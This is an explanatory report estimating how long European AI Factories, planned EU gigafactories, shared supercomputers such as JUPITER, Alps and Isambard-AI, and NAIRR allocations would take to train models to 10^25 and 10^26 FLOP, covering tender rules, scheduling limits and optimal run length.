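The European Union is building AI computing in two tiers, AI Factories and much larger gigafactories. EuroHPC JU and national governments pay for the AI Factories' supercomputers. A private consortium would finance and run a gigafactory, with public bodies buying some of the computing time. JUPITER, at Jülich, is the largest AI Factory machine. In the middle case, the next-largest AI Factory machines running today would need nearly three months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than two years to reach 10^26. A full-size gigafactory would probably reach 10^25 in four to ten days and 10^26 in one to three months, but the first may not open until 2028.

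### AI Factories other than JUPITER

EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, plus 13 "antennas" (smaller centres linked to a factory elsewhere). Many of the factories still rely on supercomputers older than the programme, such as MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, Leonardo in Bologna and LUMI in Kajaani, Finland. By the end of August 2026, EuroHPC JU had signed six contracts for new or upgraded AI machines.

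IT4LIA, also in Bologna, is the largest of the six with a known chip count. EuroHPC JU (2026) gives its speed as more than 160 exaFLOP/s for inference. itnews' *Europe Launches Largest AI Supercomputing Build in History with 35 NVIDIA Systems* lists over 8,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs and 82 exaFLOP/s for training. Both speeds appear to be for low-precision arithmetic with sparsity, at eight and four times the 16-bit peak. At about 2.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU, that peak is about 20 exaFLOP/s, a little below JUPITER's.

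Two smaller machines on order use the same chip. MeluXina-AI in Luxembourg will have 1,008 GPUs, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), and HammerHAI in Stuttgart will have more than 850, according to itnews. The times below are in days and are for a training run that uses the whole machine.

| Machine | Chips | Status | 10^25, high case | 10^25, middle | 10^25, low | 10^26, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
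| IT4LIA | 8,000 GB200 | ordered April 2026 | 14 | 18 | 28 | 181 |
| LUMI | 11,912 MI250X | running since 2022 | 63 | 79 | 121 | 793 |
| MareNostrum 5, before its upgrade | 4,480 H100 | running since 2023 | 65 | 82 | 124 | 816 |
| Leonardo | 13,824 A100 | running since 2022 | 67 | 84 | 128 | 839 |
| MeluXina-AI | 1,008 GB200 | ordered July 2026 | 115 | 144 | 219 | 1,440 |
| HammerHAI | 850 GB200 | ordered March 2026 | 136 | 170 | 259 | 1,700 |

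MeluXina-AI and HammerHAI can't reach 10^25 FLOP within 90 days in any of the three cases. MeluXina-AI's GPUs will also be split between two sites, in Bissen and Bettembourg, so a single run would have to span both or use only part of the machine.

LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo are borderline. All three would finish within 90 days in the middle case, but that case leaves out stoppages. If the job were productive 90% of the time, LUMI would take 88 days, MareNostrum 5 would take 91 and Leonardo 93. In the low case, all three would need about four months. Leonardo has the best chance of beating the middle case, because its older A100s are easier to keep busy, as the AxoNN test on Perlmutter showed. LUMI has the worst chance, because the Poro team got 18% of peak there with only 512 GPUs, and at that rate the whole machine would take 141 days.

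The result is close enough that LUMI's chip count also matters. The table assumes 2,978 nodes with four GPUs each, or 11,912 GPUs. Wikipedia's article *LUMI* gives 10,240, which would put the middle case at 92 days. But the article also gives a theoretical peak of more than 550 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, which is too high for that many MI250Xs.

### Machines without a published chip count

LUMI-AI, the successor to LUMI, may be the largest of the new machines. EuroHPC JU (2026) ordered it in August for €387.8 million, with AMD's MI430X GPUs, and expects it to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity. AMD schedules deployment for the second half of 2027. If "AI capacity" means 16-bit speed, LUMI-AI would have a peak of about 46 exaFLOP/s and reach 10^25 FLOP in 8 days and 10^26 in 79. If it means 8-bit speed, LUMI-AI would be only about five times as fast as LUMI in 16-bit, because LUMI's chips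 are no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic. The times would then double to 16 and 159 days.

Judging by its price, LUMI-AI is more likely to be about as fast as JUPITER than twice as fast. IT4LIA costs €290 million for 20 exaFLOP/s, and at the same rate LUMI-AI's €387.8 million would buy about 27 exaFLOP/s, though a newer chip should give somewhat more performance per euro.

The size of the MareNostrum 5 upgrade also has to be estimated from its price. EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5’s AI Capabilities* (2026) gives a budget of around €129 million and says installation would start in early 2026, but doesn't specify the type or number of chips. IT4LIA works out at about €36,000 per GPU and MeluXina-AI at €79,000, maintenance included. At those prices, the Spanish budget would buy between 1,600 and 3,600 GB200s. The new part alone would then take between 40 and 90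 days to reach 10^25 FLOP in the middle case.

Alice Recoque, in France, is harder to estimate. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists it among machines already deployed and calls it exascale, meaning it should reach at least 1 exaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. Other EuroHPC JU announcements from the same summer say only that the EU has procured it, so it may not be open. The 16-bit peak is about 11 times the Linpack score on Frontier and 23 times on JUPITER. If Alice Recoque's ratio is between those two and it scores 1 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, it would take 16 to 33 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, though this is little more than a guess.

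The sixth contract is for Mimer, in Linköping, Sweden. NAISS expected installation later in 2026 (*Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory*, 2026).

### What the gigafactory call requires

EU governments knew by 2025 that AI Factories would not match the leading AI companies. A draft regulation from the Council of the EU (2025) said that the best of them would have up to 25,000 advanced processors, enough only for "middle-range AI models". The EU planned gigafactories in response, and EuroHPC JU opened a call for tenders for them on 30 July 2026.

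The call has two lots. Lot 1 is for four medium-scale sites and Lot 2 for three large ones. Each site would open at a modest size and then expand, if the next EU budget provides the money. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set minimum sizes in "H100-equivalents", and they are identical to the figures in the June briefing, which EuroHPC JU had marked as preliminary and non-binding. If a gigafactory actually used H100-class chips, these would be its times in days:

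| Site | Minimum size, H100-equivalents | EU contribution | 10^25, middle case | 10^26, high | 10^26, middle | 10^26, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, first phase | 25,000 | €100 million | 15 | 117 | 146 | 223 |
| Lot 2, first phase | 40,000 | €200 million | 9 | 73 | 91 | 139 |
| Lot 1, expanded | 75,000 | up to €400 million more | 5 | 39 | 49 | 74 |
| Lot 2, expanded | 100,000 | up to €800 million more | 4 | 29 | 37 | 56 |

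National governments must at least match the EU's money. Only the first-phase contributions are firm.

Some official summaries give the sizes as multiples of Europe's most powerful AI Factory. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU information site, says that a Lot 1 site must start with at least as many of the most advanced processors as that AI Factory and grow to three times as many. For Lot 2, it gives up to twice as many at the start and four times as many later. These multiples agree with the tender documents, which take JUPITER as the most powerful AI Factory and put it at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. Three and four times that are 72,000 and 96,000, which the tender documents round up.

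### An H100-equivalent is not an H100

Nobody is likely to fill a new gigafactory with H100s, which will be about six years old when it opens. Under the call, bidders are to use the latest chips, which an index converts into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's GB300 scores 4.55, for instance, so 22,000 of them count as about 100,000 H100s. However, the index does not measure 16-bit speed, and training times calculated from it are too short for most new chips.

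For each number format, the index combines two speeds:

P = 1 / (1/M + 1/C)

C is how fast the chip can do arithmetic in that format, and M is a speed based on how fast it can fetch data from memory. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, C is 989 teraFLOP/s and M is about 840, so P is about 450. The final score is a weighted sum over all the formats, with 35% of the weight on 16-bit, 37.5% on 8-bit, 22.5% on 4-bit and 5% on 32-bit. The H100 can't do 4-bit arithmetic, so it scores zero for that format. Newer chips are very fast at 4-bit arithmetic and have much faster memory, so their scores rise by more than their 16-bit speeds do.

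The next table shows how many chips of each kind would meet the 100,000 minimum, and how long they would take to reach 10^26.

| Chip | Index score | Chips needed | 16-bit peak of the site, exaFLOP/s | Days to 10^26, middle case | Days to 10^26, low case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 100,000 | 99 | 37 | 56 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | 43,100 | 109 | 33 | 51 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 3.44 | 29,100 | 73 | 50 | 76 |
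| Nvidia GB300 | 4.55 | 22,000 | 55 | 66 | 100 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 7.26 | 13,800 | 55 | 66 | 100 |

The calculation assumes 16-bit peaks of 2.5 petaFLOP/s for the GB200 and GB300 and 4 petaFLOP/s for Vera Rubin. With either of the two newest Nvidia chips, a site of the minimum size would take 66 days instead of 37 to reach 10^26 FLOP, and about 6.6 days instead of 3.7 to reach 10^25. The low case may be more realistic, since the Beam run on similar chips reached only 21% of peak. However, a job on 14,000 or 22,000 chips should have far fewer failures than one on 100,000.

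The first phase looks much less impressive by this measure. A Lot 1 site could meet its minimum of 25,000 equivalents with 5,500 GB300s, whose combined 16-bit peak is 14 exaFLOP/s, about 60% of JUPITER's. It would take 26 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 263 days to reach 10^26. A Lot 2 site with 40,000 equivalents would take 165 days to reach 10^26, slightly longer than JUPITER.

Consortia may also spread a gigafactory over several sites. In Lot 2, only 75,000 of the 100,000 equivalents have to be in one place. With GB300s, a run confined to that site would take 88 days to reach 10^26. A site that adds a newer generation of chips has a similar problem, because slower and faster chips don't work well together in one job.

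The tender documents' benchmarks for bidders include average GPU utilization during training, with a target above 85%. This appears to be the share of time the GPUs are busy, as reported by monitoring software. Using 85% in the formula would wrongly cut the GB300 time from 66 days to 25.

### Will the sites be larger than the minimum?

Bidders have good reasons to exceed the minimum. Larger sites earn more points, up to 200,000 equivalents in Lot 2, and the EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. To get the full €200 million in the first phase, a Lot 2 consortium would therefore have to spend nearly €1.2 billion on equipment. At IT4LIA's price per GPU, that would buy about 32,000 GB200s, or 110,000 equivalents, nearly three times the minimum. Such a site would reach 10^26 FLOP in 45 days in the middle case.

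Power requirements suggest something similar for the expansion. An expanded Lot 2 site needs at least 150 megawatts for its computers, unless the bidder can justify less. If each GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, 22,000 would use less than a third of that. Using all 150 megawatts would take about 75,000 GB300s, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in 19 days.

These are estimates of what the rules encourage, and the bids are confidential. A consortium short of money can still propose the minimum and accept a smaller public contribution.

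### When could the first 10^26 run happen?

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) originally set a single deadline of 12 November. Tenders for Lot 2 closed on 3 December instead, and the deadline for Lot 1 was extended to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to complete their budget procedures and commit money.

The delay affects much of northern and central Europe. Agence Europe lists Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as the participating countries in Lot 1, and eight others, including Sweden and the three Baltic states, as contributors. In November, Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). If that site is in one of the Lot 1 countries, the bid has the later deadline.

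The June briefing allowed about seven weeks from the deadline to the award decision, with contracts soon after. Lot 2 contracts could therefore be ready by mid-February 2027 and Lot 1 contracts in April. A consortium then has up to 18 months to build the first phase, so a Lot 2 site that took the full 18 months would open in mid-August 2028.

If the gigafactory had the minimum 40,000 equivalents in GB300s and used all of them for one run from the first day, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in late January 2029 in the middle case, or in April in the low case. A site with 32,000 GB200s would reach it at the end of September 2028. **That is the earliest likely date for a 10^26 run on a gigafactory**, unless a consortium finishes building early. Some might, because 18 months is a maximum and a bidder with an existing data centre would mainly need to install the chips.

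Waiting for the expansion would not save time. Its funding depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and a consortium has up to 12 months to expand once the funds are available. If the expansion took 12 months from the site's opening, the full-size gigafactory would be ready in August 2029, after the smaller one could have finished the training run.

JUPITER could reach 10^26 FLOP before any of them. A run that started there on 1 January 2027 would reach that total in early June in the middle case and in late August in the low case, about a year before the first gigafactory is due to open.

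### How much of a gigafactory will public buyers get?

All the gigafactory times so far are for one user with the whole site, but public bodies will get only part of it. EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, most of it private money, and consortia can sell capacity to large cloud companies. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from the digital-policy think tank Open Future, describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand for a private business.

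The public share of capacity has no fixed size. A EuroHPC JU FAQ issued before the call said the EU and national governments would receive a percentage of total capacity over five years, but the tender documents instead limit how much they spend. The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments normally pay the same, for a total of up to 34%. They can buy more if state-aid rules allow it.

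Paying a third of the equipment cost will buy less than a third of the computing time, because the hourly price also has to cover electricity, buildings, staff, software and profit. The worked examples in the tender documents, which use prices of €2.00 to €3.50 per chip-hour, allow a rough estimate. With the prices in one example and Lot 2's mix of services, the average is €2.90. If a GPU costs €36,000, as on IT4LIA, 34% of that is about €12,300, which pays for 4,250 hours. The public share would therefore be about 10% of the 43,800 hours in five years.

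The example prices only illustrate how EuroHPC JU scores bids, and real prices could be quite different. The share would be 14% at €2.00 and 8% at €3.50. At MeluXina-AI's much higher cost per GPU, it would be about a fifth. A tenth is a reasonable central estimate, and a third is close to the most that the public contribution could buy under the 17% limits.

These are the middle-case times in days for a run that uses only the public share of a minimum-size site with GB300s:

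| Site | 10^25 on a tenth | 10^25 on 34% | 10^26 on a tenth | 10^26 on 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, first phase | 263 | 77 | 2,630 | 774 |
| Lot 2, first phase | 165 | 48 | 1,650 | 484 |
| Lot 1, expanded | 88 | 26 | 878 | 258 |
| Lot 2, expanded | 66 | 19 | 658 | 194 |

With a tenth of their capacity, only the expanded sites could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days, and none could reach the American threshold of 10^26 in less than 21 months. These times are optimistic because some of the public share will not be available for training. In the first contracts, 40% of the public time in Lot 2 and 50% in Lot 1 goes to ready-made services, such as access to models that the gigafactory hosts. If 60% were still left for training after the expansion, a Lot 2 site would need 110 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and three years to reach 10^26.

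A public buyer could finish a training run much sooner by using its hours all at once. The tender documents call for consortia to provide a single, undivided block of computing for exceptionally heavy work, such as training large foundation models. A tenth of a site over five years equals the whole site for 183 days, of which 110 would be for training. A 10^26 run on the expanded Lot 2 site would use 66 of those 110 days. At €2.50 per chip-hour, its 35 million chip-hours would cost about €87 million, and a 10^25 run about €9 million.

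However, the consortium only has to provide such a block on a "best-efforts basis". Its commercial customers would have to give up their chips for more than two months, so a public laboratory can't count on getting the whole site, even if it has paid for enough hours.

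## How long can one run hold a shared machine?

The whole-machine times assume that a training run has the machine to itself. A public supercomputer normally runs jobs from many projects at once, so a training run gets only part of the machine, in jobs that last a day or a few days each. In the middle case, a run on a quarter of JUPITER would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 62 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 620 days. A 62-day run is quite ordinary, but a team considering a 620-day run would probably get a better model by waiting and then training for a shorter time with newer methods.

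### Queues, priorities and time limits

Users of a shared supercomputer submit their programs as jobs to a scheduler. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *How Isambard works* describes the usual procedure. The user tells Slurm, the scheduler, how many GPUs the job needs and for how long, and Slurm keeps the job in a queue until enough GPUs are free. The project must also have enough node-hours left to cover the whole time requested. A 24-hour job on all 1,320 nodes of Isambard-AI's second phase needs 31,680 node-hours. Alps uses Slurm too, and so does JUPITER, judging by the sample job script in HiPACE++'s *Jupiter Booster @ JSC*, a guide for users of a physics program.

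Operators divide a machine into partitions, which are groups of nodes with their own rules. Within a partition, priority largely decides which job starts next. On Alps, according to CSCS's *Slurm*, a job's priority depends on how much of its quarterly allocation the project has used, how that compares with other projects, and how long the job has been waiting. So a team that uses its machine time faster than planned falls back in the queue. While the Slurm scheduler collects free nodes for a big job, it can run short jobs on them, which is called backfilling.

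Centres also limit the length of each job. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Job scheduling* sets the maximum at 24 hours for three reasons. The scheduler, Slurm, can't reassign a job's nodes while it is running, so long jobs make everyone else wait longer. Staff need to install security patches regularly without killing jobs. And a user who runs a job for days without saving could lose all of the work if it is interrupted.

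Jülich has used a 24-hour limit for years. Alvarez (2021), in *JUWELS (Cluster + Booster)*, gives this limit for JUWELS, JUPITER's predecessor, with six hours for projects that have little or no budget left. No job in the GPU part of JUWELS could use more than 756 nodes, about four-fifths of the total. Helmholtz AI's course for new users, *Accessing the machines, intro*, also gives 24 hours, and a later edition gives the same limit for JURECA, another Jülich machine. JUPITER probably has a similar limit for ordinary jobs.

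CSCS has a more elaborate system for the part of Alps it sets aside for machine learning. CSCS's *Clariden* describes a cluster of about 1,200 nodes, or 4,800 GPUs, with separate partitions for ordinary and very large jobs. In the United States, the University of Florida's *SLURM Partition Limits* lists a 14-day limit for GPU jobs, though the increase from seven days may be temporary.

| Machine and partition | Longest job | Other conditions |
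|---|---|---|
| JUWELS Booster, Jülich (2021) | 24 hours | At most 756 nodes |
| Clariden, "normal" | 12 hours | At most 128 nodes |
| Clariden, "preemptable" | 24 hours | At most 128 nodes; large priority jobs can interrupt it |
| Clariden, "highprio" | 3 days | More than 128 nodes; selected projects only |
| Isambard-AI phase 2 | 24 hours | Any size that the project's budget and queue limits allow |
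| University of Florida, GPU partitions | 14 days | Possibly temporary |

None of these limits is long enough for a run to reach 10^25 FLOP. Even all of JUPITER would need 12 days in the high case. Florida's two-week limit is longer, but it applies to a university cluster.

American national centres also hold special calls for very large jobs, but these jobs are short compared with language-model training runs. NERSC's *Call for Proposals for High-Impact Science at Scale on Perlmutter*, from the Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley, invites projects that need at least 256 GPU nodes at once. It offers each project up to 25,000 node-hours, enough to run 256 nodes for about four days. Projects can get more only if they show a need and use their time well.

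### Getting past the time limit

A team can get past the limit by splitting the run into a chain of jobs. Each job saves a checkpoint before its time runs out, and the next one resumes from it. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Slurm Job Management* recommends this for any work that takes more than 24 hours. The user submits many copies of the job under one name with the "singleton" setting, which prevents Slurm from running two of them at once. In the middle case, reaching 10^25 FLOP on all of Isambard-AI would take 70 jobs.

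If loading the model and getting back to full speed takes 15 minutes, a daily restart uses only about 1% of the run's time. Waiting in the queue can take far longer, because the next job needs thousands of GPUs to be free at the same moment. With a six-hour wait after every 24-hour job, the run on a quarter of JUPITER would take 78 days to reach 10^25 FLOP instead of 62, and with a one-day wait it would take 124.

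Large jobs also take computing time from the machine's other users. To start a job that needs every node, the operator has to let the running jobs finish and hold back new ones, which is called draining. PSI, a Swiss research institute, cites draining as a reason to limit job sizes on its cluster. Suppose every job on Isambard-AI lasted 24 hours and the jobs had started at random times. Draining would take a day, and each node would be idle for 12 hours on average. This would waste about 63,000 GPU-hours, less whatever Slurm recovered by backfilling.

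A single drain before a long run wastes relatively little time. But if the training job had to give up its nodes every 24 hours and wait for a new drain each time, it would waste about 35 days of the whole machine's time over 69 days. A training run on most of a machine therefore needs the centre to arrange for each job in the chain to take over the previous job's nodes.

### Bristol's preference for fast access

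Bristol's planners decided early on to accept some idle hardware to keep waits short for small jobs. Gilham listed the principle in 2024 as "Prioritise fast access over total utilisation", with interactive use and exploratory development as examples. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing has since adopted it for the whole service in its *Resource Management Model*.

This makes sense for AI researchers, who often need a few GPUs immediately to find out why a program fails. The centre keeps a small pool of nodes for such work, and one job can use up to 16 of their GPUs for eight hours at a 50% higher charge. But the principle works against very large jobs, because nodes left free for small requests aren't available to a job that needs the whole machine, and draining the machine for one makes small users wait for up to a day. Durham University does the opposite on COSMA, giving larger jobs preference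 because the machine is mainly for large-scale computation.

Bristol also expects each project to spread its machine time evenly over its lifetime, and this rule probably matters more. The centre says that using a year's allocation in one month would be unfair to others. In the middle case, 10^25 FLOP takes 8.8 million GPU-hours. Spread evenly over a year, that is about 1,000 GPUs, or 19% of phase 2, so a run that could finish in 69 days would take the full 12 months. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year at a steady rate would take 10,000 GPUs, almost twice as many as phase 2 has.

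Neither rule forbids a large run. Users may request any technically sound amount within their allocation and the queue limits, and the centre reviews its principles from time to time. Still, a team that followed the published rules would take far longer than it would with the whole machine.

### How Alps made room for Apertus

CSCS made exceptions to its normal arrangements to train Apertus. According to Coles and colleagues, the team chained its jobs with the same singleton setting that Bristol recommends. Slurm sent each job a signal shortly before its time expired, and the training program wrote a last checkpoint and shut down cleanly. CSCS also gave the team's users special priorities, extended the time limits, and made the partitions larger than the job needed, so that the next job in the chain could start without losing progress.

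More unusually, CSCS engineers changed the size of the cluster during the Apertus run. They can move a node between Alps's virtual clusters by changing a label and reconfiguring the node. They did this by hand, and added nodes to speed up training as the release deadline approached.

CSCS sometimes had to give most of Alps to other high-priority jobs, such as work related to the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award. The engineers then used the same method to guarantee the Apertus training run a minimum rate of progress. Coles and colleagues advise other centres to allow for such interruptions in the schedule from the start. Large-scale training of the two Apertus models lasted from March to early August 2025, and the core of the whole campaign took about eight months.

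CSCS now offers some of this as a standard service. Its "highprio" partition lets selected projects run on more than 128 nodes for three days at a time and can stop lower-priority jobs to make room, which avoids a long drain. A new run on 4,096 GPUs would occupy 85% of Clariden and, at 32% utilization, reach 10^25 FLOP in a chain of 30 three-day jobs. The run would lose about two days if CSCS used all of the four hours it reserves for maintenance every Wednesday morning.

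### Times on part of a machine

Sharing adds one quantity to the formula for training time:

time = whole-machine time / s

Here s is the run's average share of the machine over calendar time, from 0 to 1, including any days when the run has no nodes. Apertus used 4,096 GPUs, which is 38% of the GH200s in Alps. A run that always had that many would take 89 days to reach 10^25 FLOP in the middle case. If it spent a quarter of the time waiting in the queue, s would fall to 29% and the run would take 119 days. The low case already includes an allowance for stoppages, so adding all of the waiting time to it would count some delays twice.

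| Share of machine | Chips | 10^25, middle case | 10^25, low case | 10^26, middle case | 10^26, low case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of JUPITER | 11,768 | 31 days | 47 days | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |
| Quarter of JUPITER | 5,884 | 62 days | 95 days | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| Tenth of JUPITER | 2,354 | 155 days | 237 days | 4.3 years | 6.5 years |
| Alps, as for Apertus | 4,096 | 89 days | 136 days | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |
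| Alps, largest ordinary job | 512 | 714 days | 1,088 days | 20 years | 30 years |
| Half of Isambard-AI | 2,640 | 139 days | 211 days | 3.8 years | 5.8 years |

The formula assumes that utilization stays the same, so it somewhat overstates how much longer a run takes on a small share of the machine. A quarter of JUPITER has 5,884 chips, not many more than the Apertus run used, so it could plausibly reach the middle case. A job on the whole machine might reach only the low case and take 24 days. The quarter would then take 2.6 times as long as the whole machine, rather than four times.

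A quarter is also a generous share for one project. Germany's national centres classed a project as "large-scale" if it needed at least 2% of a system's annual output, according to a JUWELS-era notice in HPCwire, *Jülich Supercomputing Centre Announces Calls for Computing Time Applications*. With 2% of JUPITER, a run would take more than two years to reach even 10^25 FLOP in the middle case.

### When is a run too long to be worth starting?

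A team that trains for three years has to use three-year-old methods at the end. *The Longest Training Run* (2022), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compares runs that finish on the same date. Starting earlier gives a team more days of training but worse hardware and less efficient training methods. Beyond a certain length, a team that starts another month earlier loses more from outdated technology than it gains from the extra computation.

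Suppose better hardware and methods together double the effective compute from a day's training every eight months. One team trains for 24 months. Another starts 12 months later with the same daily budget and finishes at the same time. The second team trains for half as long but gets 2.8 times as much effective compute per day, so it ends up with 1.4 times as much in total.

The general result is simple. If progress is exponential and a run is stuck with the technology it started with, then the value of a run of length L that ends on a given date is proportional to:

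L × 2^(−L/D)

D is the time technology takes to double the value of a day's training. The best run length, L, is about 1.44 × D, and a longer run gives a worse result. Counting only hardware progress, at the rate Epoch AI assumed in 2022, gave a limit of about three and a half years. Including better training methods reduced it to 14 or 15 months. Growing budgets would shorten it further, because a team that starts later can also afford more chips.

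Epoch AI's later work suggests a shorter maximum length for a run. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Combining that with the 2022 rate for hardware gives a maximum of roughly nine months. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the training runs of leading AI companies would stop getting longer by around 2027.

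A public laboratory's position is slightly different because its supercomputer stays the same for years. A team that can't expect a faster machine gains from waiting only if training methods improve, so the limit on run length rises to about eleven and a half months. A team that expects a new machine soon has a much stronger reason to wait, as in the British example of a run to 10^26 FLOP. Nine months to a year is therefore a reasonable range for the limit. If methods now improve twice as fast as the 2024 estimate, the limit on an unchanged machine falls below six months.

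This is how much compute a single run could accumulate in nine months (276 days):

| Machine or share | Middle case, FLOP | Low case, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All of JUPITER | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Quarter of JUPITER | 4.4 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| All of Alps | 8.1 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| 4,096 GPUs of Alps | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| All of Isambard-AI | 4.0 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

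All of them pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only the whole of JUPITER passes the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 FLOP in nine months, a project would need 56% of JUPITER in the middle case or 86% in the low case. All of Alps would take 340 days in the middle case, which is within the limit only if the team expects no better hardware. Among the American machines, El Capitan and Aurora would finish in time even in the low case. Frontier would finish in time in the middle case (251 days) but not in the low case (382 days).

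The limit is soft. By the same formula, a run twice as long as the best length gives 26% less effective compute than the best run ending on the same date. The longer run uses twice the machine time for a worse result, but the model might still be useful. The formula also assumes that a team can't adopt new methods partway through a run, although teams can usually improve the later training data or adjust the software.

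A team can also avoid the problem by building on its own earlier model, as the Swiss did with Apertus 1.5. Each round of training then uses current methods, and the compute from every round still counts towards the European threshold.

Better methods let a team train an equally good model with fewer operations, but they don't reduce the number needed to reach a legal threshold. A laboratory that shortens its run for the reasons Epoch AI gives may therefore end up with a better model that stays below the threshold.

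### Reserving a machine for a national project

A centre or its funders can change all these scheduling rules. CSCS treats its usual job sizes as a usage policy and doesn't enforce them in Slurm. Slurm also lets operators reserve nodes for particular work, so a government that wanted a national model could ask for a reservation covering most of a machine. The run would then have a share close to 1 and no queue.

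Britain already has much of what it would need to reserve a public supercomputer for one training run. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology allocates most of Isambard-AI's time, and the university that hosts the machine has only 5%, according to *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025). The University of Bristol reports that the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme gives the companies it backs dedicated access to the machine. That is still far from giving one company every chip, but it shows that ministers are willing to set computing time aside for a national purpose.

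Reserving a whole machine long enough to reach the European threshold would be feasible. In the middle case, it would take 69 days on Isambard-AI, or 19% of a year's capacity, and 16 days on JUPITER, or 4%. Other users would have to postpone their work, but most could plan around a closure announced well in advance.

Isambard-AI would need 693 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP even with no other users, which is far too long for a sensible run. JUPITER could reach it in 155 to 237 days, but this would take 43% to 65% of a year's capacity away from Europe's scientists. No single government could easily order that, because EuroHPC JU and the German federal and state governments, which shared the cost of JUPITER, would probably all have to agree.

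## Do NAIRR and other compute allocations add up to either threshold?

Few research teams will ever have most of a supercomputer to themselves. They usually get an allocation, which is a budget of GPU-hours to spend within about a year. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 7 to 13 million GPU-hours on H100-class chips, hundreds or thousands of times more than an ordinary allocation provides. Two European awards were nominally large enough in the middle case, and a third may be, but two of these three awards cover several models and the other will probably go to a model that needs less compute. No award comes near the 70 to 134 million GPU-hours needed for 10^26 FLOP.

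### What NAIRR is

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to AI computing. It pools time that federal agencies and companies contribute on machines they already run, and has no supercomputer of its own. Researchers apply for time through a single website. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the programme, which began as a pilot in January 2024. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that it served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

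NAIRR is now partway between a pilot and a permanent programme. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will set up an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money is for a portal, user support and coordination, so it adds no chips. According to NSF, the centre will move suitable parts of the pilot into long-term infrastructure. In November, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) described the centre as still defining how a permanent NAIRR will work. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law.

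*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the systems on offer in January. Many of the chips are old. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, so an hour on one equals about 0.32 hours on an H100-class chip. An hour on the older V100 equals about 0.13 hours on an H100-class chip.

| System | GPUs | H100-class equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, Texas | 608 GH200 | 608 |
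| DeltaAI, Illinois | 456 H100 | 456 |
| Expanse AI, San Diego | 136 H100 | 136 |
| Bridges-2, Pittsburgh, and Anvil AI, Purdue | 160 H100 | 160 |
| Delta, Illinois | 400 A100, 400 A40 | 187 |
| Jetstream-2, Indiana | 360 A100 | 114 |
| Smaller and older GPU systems | 144 A100, 472 V100, 360 RTX 5000 | 137 |
| **Total** | | **about 1,800** |

The total is about a third of Isambard-AI. It leaves out some unusual AI processors, such as two Cerebras machines in Pittsburgh, which would be hard to combine with GPUs in one training run.

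### What one NAIRR project gets

Some awards are very small. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions 5,000 hours on Lonestar, a Texas system, for the work of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If those are hours on single A100s, they are equivalent to about 1,600 H100-class hours. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the middle case would take 5,600 times as many H100-class hours.

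Companies have supplied some of the bigger awards. NVIDIA gave researchers at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. With eight GPUs per server, that minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 380 times as many GPU-hours on H100s, or 1,200 times as many on A100s. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) describes a larger option, a dedicated cluster of 32 servers for long computing campaigns. Three months on that cluster would provide 550,000 GPU-hours, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would still take 16 times as many on H100s or 50 times as many on A100s.

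One project could not have reached 10^25 FLOP even with a company's whole donation. According to FedTech (2024), Nvidia's first contribution was effectively 1,000 server-months. That is 5.8 million GPU-hours, which would yield 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s in the middle case and only 2.1 × 10^24 on A100s. Dahan and colleagues listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google cloud services as paused in January 2026. Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company that was still on the list, promised one million H100 GPU-hours for a range of projects, according to NSF. That is about a ninth of what one run to 10^25 FLOP would need.

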